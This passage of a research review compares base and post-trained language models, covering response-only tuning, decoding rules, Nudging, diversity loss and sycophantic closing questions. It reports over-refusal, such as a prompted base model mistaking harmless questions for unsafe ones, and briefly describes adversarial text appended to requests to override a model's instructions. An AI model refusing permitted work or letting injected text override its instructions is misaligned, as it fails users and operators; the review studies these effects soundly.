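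Training on responses probably works because base models can already match responses to requests. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave a higher probability to the response written for a request than to one written for a different request 80.4 percent of the time, compared with 77.4 percent for the instruction-tuned version. A base model rarely writes either response because it gives even more probability to text that no assistant would produce, such as another question. Training on responses makes responses in general more probable, and the model's existing ability to match them to requests makes the right one more likely than the others.

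The team then trained models on a single task whose responses would not suit most requests, such as writing poems from their titles, and tested the models on general requests.

| Training data | Llama-2-7B wins | OLMo-7B wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA responses without requests | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
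| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

(The paper's introduction gives 23.7 percent for the poetry-trained Llama model, which is the figure for mathematics in its results.)

A model trained only on poems still wrote biographies and recipes when asked. The narrow training left only small traces. For example, a model trained only on mathematics often ended ordinary answers with four hash signs and a number, as its training examples did. The exception was the model trained on chess, which answered almost every request with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the openings of chess games are so predictable that the model learned to start one whatever the request.

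These percentages come from a comparison with a model tuned on only 1,030 instruction examples, so winning 43 percent of the time is far from matching a commercial assistant. The two base models are also from 2023 and early 2024. OLMo-7B's developers had not deliberately put instruction data in its pretraining text, so deliberately added data probably doesn't explain the effect.

### Three hand-written rules

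If such different kinds of training all produce instruction following, the necessary change may be simple. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by writing the change by hand. Their program assigns a score $r(w, x)$ to each token $w$ after the text $x$, and the software combines it with the base model's probability:

$$p(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\, e^{r(w, x)}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. A score of +1 multiplies a token's probability by about 2.7 before this rescaling, and a score of −5 divides it by about 150. The program has three rules:

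| Rule | Tokens affected | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Favor ending | End-of-sequence token, after $n$ tokens of response | $+15n/250$ |
| 2. Fixed changes | Left angle bracket (two forms) and vertical bar | −4 |
| | "I" (two forms) | −5 |
| | "We" and "What" | −3 |
| | "should" | −6 |
| | Asterisk, hyphen, one hash sign, two hash signs, a run of spaces, line break, exclamation mark | +1 |
| 3. Penalize reuse | Every token already in the response | −1.5 |

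The angle bracket and bar appear in the chat markers, which base models tend to copy. "I", "We" and "should" often led the models to refuse requests mistakenly. The symbols with a positive score encourage lists and headings. The published code differs slightly from the table. It gives "What" a score of −5 and applies the third rule to the words of the request too, which should also discourage the model from copying the request.

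With all three rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4 percent of comparisons with the instruction-tuned model, about as many as after training on mathematics. Removing the first rule, for ending a reply, lowered the win rate most, to 10.4 percent. Removing the second lowered it to 16.3 percent, and removing the third to 14.3 percent.

That rule raises the end token's probability whether or not the answer is complete, but the base model already makes that token more likely where a text can stop. Suppose the base model gives the end token a probability of 0.1 percent after a full sentence and 0.0001 percent in the middle of one. After 100 tokens, the rule raises these to about 29 percent and 0.04 percent, so the reply will probably end soon, and at the end of a sentence. But the rule keeps raising the probability as the reply gets longer. In practice every response ended within 250 tokens, so the rule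 would cut short a long report or program. Hewitt and colleagues also print three unselected outputs and consider only one of them a really good answer.

### Words from a small post-trained model

Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *Nudging*, replace fixed rules with a small post-trained model that helps a large base model at the points where it is unsure. Their method builds on the token-shift results. With a threshold of 0.5 on the probability of the base model's top token, only 11 percent of positions fell below it, but these included over 80 percent of the shifted ones. Generation then works as follows:

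1. The base model writes until the probability of its top token falls below a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4.
2. The small model continues from the same text, and the software keeps only its first word.
3. The base model takes over again.
4. If the small model's short continuation contains its end token, the software adds the whole continuation and stops.

The software exchanges whole words because the two models may have different tokenizers. The models can come from different developers, provided both can continue the same text. In most tests the small model supplied about 10 percent of the tokens. Adding Llama-2-7B-chat to Llama-2-70B reduced generation speed by 13 percent.

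The table gives average scores on eleven tests of mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge.

| Family and sizes | Large base model | Small post-trained model | Nudging with both | Large post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70B and 7B | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 2, 27B and 2B | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo, 7B and 1B | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

URIAL did much worse on the same tests, averaging 47.6, 59.8 and 16.2, although it did about as well as Nudging on open-ended requests. A fixed prompt can guide how a model begins an answer, while the small model can also steer later steps. In one arithmetic problem, the base model immediately gave a wrong answer. When the small model inserted "So, let's", the base model worked through the problem and got it right.

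The method failed when neither model could do the task. Asked to praise the user in a sentence whose words all begin with Y, Gemma 2 with Nudging returned "You are a helpful assistant.", a line from its prompt. The Llama 3 results on GSM8K are more worrying, because the small model did better alone than with the large one. The 8-billion-parameter post-trained model solved 73.3 percent of the problems, the 70-billion-parameter base model solved 39.7 percent, and the two together solved 68.5 percent. Fei and colleagues explain that Llama 3's post-training had strengthened mathematics, coding and reasoning as well as format. The small model therefore had skills that the large base model lacked. Post-training has expanded considerably since then, so this problem has probably become more common.

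### Control signals in pretraining

A developer can also build in a means of control during pretraining. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu et al., 2026) starts from the same mixture formula that explains why a base model might continue a question as a quiz or a forum thread. An ordinary model infers from the context what features the coming text will have, such as its topic or style. Whoever writes the context can change that inference, which is why a hostile prompt can override an operator's instructions. If the model instead receives the features as a separate input, its predictions no longer depend on inferring them from the context.

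Mancelle-3B has two parts. One reads the control features, and the other writes text and can read the first part's output but not change it. The team produced the features by cutting the training documents into segments of about 256 tokens and running them through another language model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activations into features people can label. Filtering and grouping these features left 844 controls. The team also joined pieces of different documents so that the earlier text did little to predict what came next and the model had to rely on the controls. When the operator sets no controls, the model predicts its own for the next segment.

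The team then told models to include specific concepts in their answers, and let an automated attacker add text to the request to stop them. Under one attack, Mancelle-3B kept about 90 percent of its original score for expressing the concept, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with the concept named in an ordinary prompt, kept 26 percent. A version of Pythia-2.8B that the team had trained to follow such instructions kept 85 percent, so ordinary training can provide much of this resistance. Under a stronger attack that optimized the model's input directly, the Pythia model kept only 33 to 42 percent, while Mancelle-3B kept at least 81 percent.

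Castillo and colleagues' conditional pretraining doesn't remove the need for instruction tuning. Mancelle-3B still had supervised training on more than 500 million tokens of conversations and tasks before these tests, which covered concepts in short answers but not whether a model ends its turn or keeps a persona. It scored slightly below the tuned Pythia model on most of the published benchmarks, which the team attributes to repeating its pretraining data almost ten times. Operators can't add the control channel to an existing base model without training it again, so the method can't repair one for now, though future base models may include it.

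### How much does post-training add?

All of these experiments bear on the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that pretraining provides nearly all of an assistant's knowledge and skill. The disagreement about it continues partly because people mean different things by "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose to measure it by the length of a program. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, the complexity is:

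$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score of } P \text{ with access to } \theta \ge \delta\}$$

A program might contain a prompt, a small training set or extra weights. The team used the model itself to compress prompts and training examples, so text the model already predicts well takes up little space. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest possible program, so the results are the shortest programs the team found.

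Before any adaptation, the three base models in the study solved between 2.6 and 29.6 percent of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2 percent. These results came from checkpoints at the end of the first training stage, before the midtraining that introduced Olmo 3's instruction data.

Other results show that base models often need far more. The best score found for the base version of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, was 58.4 percent on GSM8K, with a program of about 6 gigabytes. The post-trained version reached 82.8 percent, and adding more than about a kilobyte made little difference. Post-training thus made good performance easy to reach and raised the best score by 24 points. That increase is hard to call superficial, though SmolLM3's post-training had included GSM8K's training problems.

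A short program may also take considerable work to find. The measure counts the bytes of the finished prompt but not the examples, trials and computing time used to produce it. It is therefore more useful for studying what pretraining supplied than for estimating the resources an operator would need.

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, give the strongest evidence that a base model can produce an assistant's answers. They prompted Llama 2 and Mistral base models with examples and hints about what the post-trained model's answer contained. The base models' answers resembled the post-trained model's answers as closely as those resembled one another. But an operator would need the post-trained model's answer to write such hints. With URIAL alone, the base version of Llama-2-7B scored 4.00 out of 5 for helpfulness on controversial questions, compared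 with 4.78 for the chat version.

Reasoning is the main point of dispute. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) counts knowledge as superficial if a model can gain it from changes to its output layer alone. Such changes were enough for safety and avoiding toxic language, but left a gap in mathematics and in truthful answers to misleading questions. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that changing the output layer is an inefficient way to adapt a model, so the remaining gap doesn't show that the knowledge is missing. Their own programs were shorter and more accurate.

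*What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied the token-shift method to a 32-billion-parameter model that writes out long reasoning, comparing its token choices with those of 1.5-billion-parameter models from the same family. For an ordinary post-trained model and its base model, disagreement fell as the text got longer and stayed low. With the reasoning model, disagreement first dropped to about 20 percent of tokens, then rose to about 30 percent. The large difference in size could explain some of this, but not all of it, because a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model agreed with the large one throughout.

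Much of the disagreement came at the start of sentences, on words such as "Wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively", so the researchers had the reasoning model write the first few tokens of a sentence and a smaller model finish it. On four difficult tests, this kept 86 to 100 percent of the reasoning model's performance with 30 to 50 percent less computation. The smaller model could evidently carry out many of the steps but still relied on the reasoning model to determine when to check a result or try another approach.

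### Safety and agents

URIAL's high safety scores, including 4.96 out of 5 for Llama-2-70B, come from 200 direct requests, with no attempt to talk the model out of its instructions. Castillo and colleagues found that text added to a request could cancel most of an instruction's effect even in a post-trained model, and a base model with only a prompt has no other safeguard. A prompt can also make a model too cautious. OLMo with URIAL mistook harmless questions for unsafe ones and solved none of the coin-flip puzzles in Fei and colleagues' tests.

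There is even less evidence about agents. None of the instruction-following tests above required a model to call a tool, read the result or recover from an error, and none lasted more than two exchanges. Lin and colleagues write that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need training. The drop in URIAL's scores between a first request and a follow-up is a bad sign for a task with fifty steps. The closest thing to a direct test is the harness from Oh and colleagues, and even with it the base models solved far fewer BFCL tasks on one attempt than post-trained models did in their own format.

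### Substitutes for each function

| What post-training supplies | Cheapest outside substitute | How well the substitute works |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a single request | Three sample exchanges in the prompt | Well; close to early chat models, behind newer ones |
| Handling follow-ups | Sample exchanges with two turns | Partly; closes over half the gap for Llama-3.1-8B |
| Ending the turn | Stop sequence | Well if a known marker follows the answer, otherwise poorly |
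| Avoiding loops | Penalty on repeated sequences | Well in post-trained models, with some harm to exact copying |
| A stable persona | Self-description with sample answers | Unknown in long conversations |
| Refusing harmful requests | A sample refusal in the prompt | Well on direct requests; unreliable across wordings |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Words from a small post-trained model | Well with Llama 2, Gemma 2 and OLMo; poorly with Llama 3 |
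| Correct tool calls | Plain-text harness with a parser | Partly; most tasks still fail on one attempt |
| Succeeding every time | Retries with a checker | Well if the checker is reliable and failures do no harm |

The table contradicts the strong form of Teeple's claim that post-training comes only as a bundle. An operator can add a way to end replies without adding a tendency to refuse, and can write sample answers that don't close with a question. But the substitutes do interfere with one another. A stop sequence can cut off a list of practice questions, a penalty can damage the field names in a tool call, and every example added to a prompt gives a base model something else to copy.

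Hewitt and colleagues' results also give the claim some support. Training on poems and arithmetic unintentionally taught their models to follow general requests. A model may learn behaviors together if they occur together in the pretraining text, so training it to end its turn could also teach it other assistant habits, including the closing question.

Teeple could test this with small-scale instruction tuning. He could collect about a thousand responses in the style he wants, none ending in a question, and train the base model on them. On present evidence, the tuned model would handle conversation better than the base model would with any prompt. He could then count the closing questions in a few hundred replies to see whether the habit had come back.

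## What post-training takes away

Post-training turns a base model into a far more dependable assistant, but some people still want the base model. They expect its output to be more varied, its knowledge and reasoning to be undamaged by later training, and its answers to be free of an assistant's flattery and hedging. There is good evidence that its output is more varied but weak evidence that it reasons better, and there are few experiments on where the flattery and hedging come from.

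### Sampling from a stated distribution

Some tasks need varied answers to the same question. Researchers who use a language model to imitate survey respondents ask it a question repeatedly and hope the answers will vary as people's do. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested whether models can produce this kind of variation. When they asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78 percent of 200 calls.

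They measured the error by total variation distance. If $p_i$ is the intended share of outcome $i$ and $q_i$ is its share of the model's answers, the distance is:

$$\text{TV}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

GPT-4o should have answered A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent of the time, but it always answered A. Each share was off by 0.3, so the distance between the target and actual distributions is half the sum of these differences, or 0.3. A distance of 0 means the two distributions match perfectly, and 1 means they have no outcome in common.

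The team then gave base and post-trained models five target distributions: an even choice among five options, a fair coin, a 70/30 split, and two uneven distributions over five options. The table shows the average distance from the target.

| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

For OLMo-2, the distance grew with every stage, from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after instruction tuning, 0.411 after preference training and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Each stage starts from the previous one, so these figures don't show what a stage would do alone. Extra training in general does not seem to be the cause, since Qwen2.5-Coder, which had far more pretraining on top of the same Qwen base model, had a distance of 0.168.

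A model that always gives a single most likely option would average 0.54, the same as the post-trained Qwen. A model that ignores the requested shares and picks evenly among the options would average 0.18, slightly better than any of the three base models in the table. The base models therefore seem to do well mostly because they spread their answers out. They partly followed the 70/30 split, but they missed both uneven five-option targets by at least 0.30. The post-trained Llama came closer to the 70/30 split than its base version did, with a distance of 0.02 against 0.15.

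Raising the temperature can't fix the post-trained models. On some targets, GPT-4o's top answer had a log-probability 14 higher than the next one, or odds of about 1.2 million to one. Turning those odds into a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but the API allows at most 2.

A better solution is to ask for the whole distribution at once. GPT-4o's average distance was 0.03 when it listed the probabilities in a single call and 0.52 when it gave one answer per call. Listing them is easy if the prompt already contains the target, but the method also helped on 100 real survey questions. The model's estimates of how the public had answered were off by 0.22 on average, while the combined answers of 100 simulated respondents were off by 0.46. Ordinary software can then sample from the stated probabilities, so an operator doesn't need a base model for this.

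Unpredictability matters more when a model has an opponent. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) had versions of Llama 3.1 play rock-paper-scissors against a program that could see their probabilities for the next move. The 70-billion-parameter base model lost 15 percentage points more of its rounds than it won, compared with 21 to 50 points for the post-trained versions. Perfectly random play would break even. Base models also did best at a hiding game, but their choices were still biased. When asked for a number from 0 to 10, they chose 7 most often, though much less often than the post-trained models did.

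### Variety among answers

Post-training also makes longer answers more alike. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) generated 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks with versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. These included Think, which is trained to write out its reasoning, Instruct, which answers directly, and RL-Zero, which is trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. They measured how much each version's answers differed in meaning and compared this with the base model.

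| Version | Change in instruction tuning | Change in preference training | Change in reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7% | 93% |

Models can lose variety at different stages of post-training. Think learned from the outputs of two teacher models, and nearly all of its loss came during instruction tuning. Instruct had examples from more sources and lost more variety in preference training. The broader range of examples probably explains this difference, but that isn't proven because the two versions also differ in other ways. Turning off Think's written reasoning didn't restore its variety. All models ran at a temperature of 0.6, although the developer recommends 1.0 for the base model, so the comparison probably understates the base model's variety.

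Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 83 percent of the loss remained on a test of following exact instructions, but less than 10 percent remained on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Most of the variety that post-training removed on HumanEval would therefore be of little use to an operator who wants working code.

After post-training, the effective number of different stories among 16 attempts fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, but the post-trained versions won more than 97 percent of comparisons with the base model. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, is also a post-trained model and may favor a familiar style. In a small poetry contest run by West and Potts, human judges found the base models' poems the most original and the post-trained models' poems generally more pleasant. A writer looking for ideas might reasonably prefer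 the base model and discard most of its output.

### Canopy Entropy and the effect of length

Cheng and colleagues object that most comparisons of diversity ignore length. A long text reuses more words than a short one and can look less varied for that reason alone, and post-trained models usually write longer replies. Their own measure, Canopy Entropy, treats all possible replies to a prompt as the branches of a tree. At each step, it takes the entropy of the model's choice, including the choice to stop:

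$$H_t = -\sum_z p_t(z) \log p_t(z)$$

Entropy is 0 if one token is certain and 0.69 if two are equally likely. Canopy Entropy adds up these values over a reply of $N$ steps and averages the totals over replies and prompts:

$$\text{CE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{N} H_t\right]$$

The team proves that Canopy Entropy (CE) equals the total uncertainty about a reply's length and content, so $e^{\text{CE}}$ works as an effective number of possible replies. For a reply with ten steps and two equally likely choices at each, CE is 6.9 and the effective number is 1,024.

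| Model | Mathematics, base | Mathematics, post-trained | Stories, base | Stories, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56 | 41 | 445 | 454 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 458 | 108 | 1,320 | 471 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 487 | 57 | 692 | 892 |

Post-training reduced the total in mathematics but raised it for stories in two of the three model families. The post-trained models in those two families had fewer options at each step but wrote longer stories, while the base models often fell into completion traps and wrote little. Controlling for length doesn't remove the narrowing, because the effective number of choices per token fell in all 12 combinations of model and task, including a drop from 8.7 to 2.2 in Gemma's stories.

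Post-training does change how the uncertainty is spread. Among a base model's replies to the same prompt, longer ones usually had lower entropy per token, which Cheng and colleagues interpret as growing redundancy. Post-training raised the correlation between length and entropy per token in 11 of the 12 combinations. For Qwen's code, the correlation rose from −0.41 to 0.61, so longer programs tended to be less predictable per token. For stories, it was still slightly negative in two of the three post-trained models.

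Repetition loops could explain some of the base models' result, because a looping reply is long and almost certain at every step. But a few extreme replies don't seem to explain all of it, since rank correlations rose in all 12 combinations. A string of random words would also have high entropy without carrying useful information, so the team checked whether entropy went with differences in meaning. The link was nearly three times as strong after post-training, although post-trained replies were still more alike at average entropy and equal length. Post-trained models have less variety, but less of it seems to come from rewording the same idea.

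### Scores on reasoning tests

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) reports that the base version of Llama3-70B outperformed the post-trained version on GSM8K when the prompt contained no examples. Measured by pass@20, the base model solved 90.82 percent of the problems and the post-trained model 58.15 percent. With eight worked examples in the prompt, the difference shrank from 32.67 points to 3.86.

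The base model's 20 attempts varied much more than the post-trained model's. For the base model, the software started each attempt with a different one of the 20 most likely first tokens and then always took the top token. For the post-trained model, it sampled at a temperature of 0.05. At that temperature, if two tokens have probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, the software picks the likelier one 99.97 percent of the time, so the 20 attempts must have been nearly identical. Varied attempts can raise a score a great deal. A model with only an 11 percent chance of solving each problem on any independent attempt will solve about 90 percent of the problems at least once in 20 tries. The test thus compared something close to the base model's pass@20 with the post-trained model's pass@1.

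The answer formats differed too. A small language model extracted the base models' answers from ordinary text, while the post-trained models had to put their reasoning and answer into JSON. Some of the scores are hard to believe. The post-trained Kimi-K2, which has a trillion parameters, solved 67.63 percent of these school problems, while the much smaller post-trained Qwen3-0.6B solved 84.84 percent. With eight examples, Kimi-K2 reached 95.83 percent, so the format probably caused many of its failures.

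Grading errors had a large effect on MATH-500 scores. The base version of Qwen3-14B led by 10.8 points under one grading program and by 0.8 under another. For Qwen3-8B, the base version's lead fell from 12.4 points to zero. The programs sometimes rejected a correct fraction because of how the model had typeset it.

Munjal and colleagues also report that base models did better on MedCalc, a test of medical calculations, with the largest gap for a 3-billion-parameter Llama. But the base versions of that model and SmolLM-3B have the same scores, to two decimal places, in six of seven categories. This looks like a copying mistake, and it affects the two largest gaps in the comparison.

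Munjal and colleagues leave a comparison with identical sampling settings to future work. The Olmo 3 experiment is a fairer comparison because it used the same settings for every version. On GSM8K, the base model solved 56 percent of the problems on one attempt and Think solved 93 percent. Within 16 attempts, all versions solved 94 to 97 percent. The base model could solve nearly all of these problems but did so less reliably, as the base models did in agent tasks.

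### Knowledge lost in tuning

İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, looked for a middle way between base and post-trained models. They averaged the two sets of weights, which requires no further training:

$$W_\lambda = (1 - \lambda)\, W_{\text{base}} + \lambda\, W_{\text{post-trained}}$$

The blend is the base model at $\lambda = 0$ and the post-trained model at $\lambda = 1$. The team tested nine values of $\lambda$ for each of 18 models on 21 benchmarks with examples in the prompt. They also measured how often each blend's answers to open-ended requests beat those of an older GPT-4 model. The last column gives the change in that win rate from the post-trained model to the best blend.

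| Model | Base | Post-trained | Best blend | Post-trained share of the blend | Change in win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 | 25% | −16.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 50% | −15.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 62.5% | −0.9 |

The base version outscored the post-trained one in 9 of the 18 pairs. A blend of the two beat both in 17 pairs, though by 2.5 points at most, and choosing the best of nine blends on the same tests used for the final score slightly exaggerates that gain. For some large models, a blend closer to the post-trained version kept much of the benefit with almost no drop in win rate. Llama-3-70B, for example, improved by 4.9 percent on the tests while its win rate fell by no more than 1 percent, in relative terms.

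These scores don't directly measure lost knowledge. Only 3 of the 21 tests are mainly about world knowledge, and the others include reading comprehension, logic and classification. A model that gives long, conversational answers can also lose points because the scoring program is designed for short ones.

In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions. Its score on TriviaQA, a general knowledge quiz, fell from 65.0 to 44.0 percent. The team then examined 300 questions that the model had answered correctly before this training but not after. In 77 percent of them, the new answer was too wordy or in the wrong format. Adding four examples to the prompt recovered 90 percent of the lost answers, so most of the facts were still in the model.

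The medical training was much narrower than general post-training, so the same proportions may not apply to a commercial assistant. The team reduced the damage by penalizing the model during training for departing from the base model's predictions on Wikipedia text. This raised the TriviaQA score to 51.6 percent without lowering the medical score.

Fine-tuning on more data can make a model worse at recalling facts. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama models tuned on 1,920 examples did up to 14 percent worse on factual questions than those tuned on 240. Up to 90 percent of the changes to the weights did not improve the models' knowledge, and undoing some of them could raise the scores.

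### Flattery, hedging and closing questions

Teeple gave up his post-trained model mainly because of its manner. Instruction tuning can create habits of phrasing even without preference training, as Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) found in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*. They tuned base models and compared the results with the originals, token by token. When they trained only a small set of added weights, the changes were concentrated in the first 5 percent of each sentence, and the models mostly learned style, such as how to open a reply. When they trained all the weights, the models copied more from the training examples, including wrong details.

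If the training examples end with an offer of further help, a tuned model will probably learn to do the same. Preference training can then make such endings much more common, even if judges only slightly prefer them. Suppose a tuned model ends 20 percent of its replies with a question, and judges prefer such replies in 55 percent of comparisons when everything else is equal. That corresponds to a reward difference of 0.2. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the exact solution for preference training multiplies the odds of a closing question by $e^{0.2/0.1}$, or about 7.4, which raises the share of replies that end with one from 20 to 65 percent.

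If the judges instead prefer replies without a closing question by the same small margin, the share of replies that end with one falls to about 3 percent. In principle, a developer can therefore train this habit out of a post-trained model. Flattery may be harder to remove when it takes the form of agreeing with the user, because base models already contain most of the mechanism that makes a model repeat a stated answer.

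Measurements of style don't yet show which stage of post-training matters most in practice. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) gave 16 models the first 500 words of texts by human writers and compared the continuations with the originals. The base models continued the text, while post-trained models tended to summarize, rate or answer it unless a system prompt instructed them to continue in the same style. Most models drifted toward a more informational and explicit style, but some stayed close to the original. The comparison covers finished models, so it can't separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of preference training, and it doesn't count compliments, hedges or closing questions.

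Anyone could count how often each habit appears by sending the same few hundred messages to the Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after each training stage. To test whether further training removes closing questions, a developer could use direct preference optimization on pairs of replies that are identical except for the last question, with the shorter one marked as better. The pairs should also include some where the question is necessary, so that the model still asks when a request is unclear. The developer should also test factual recall before and after, since narrow training lowered Llama's TriviaQA score by 21 points.
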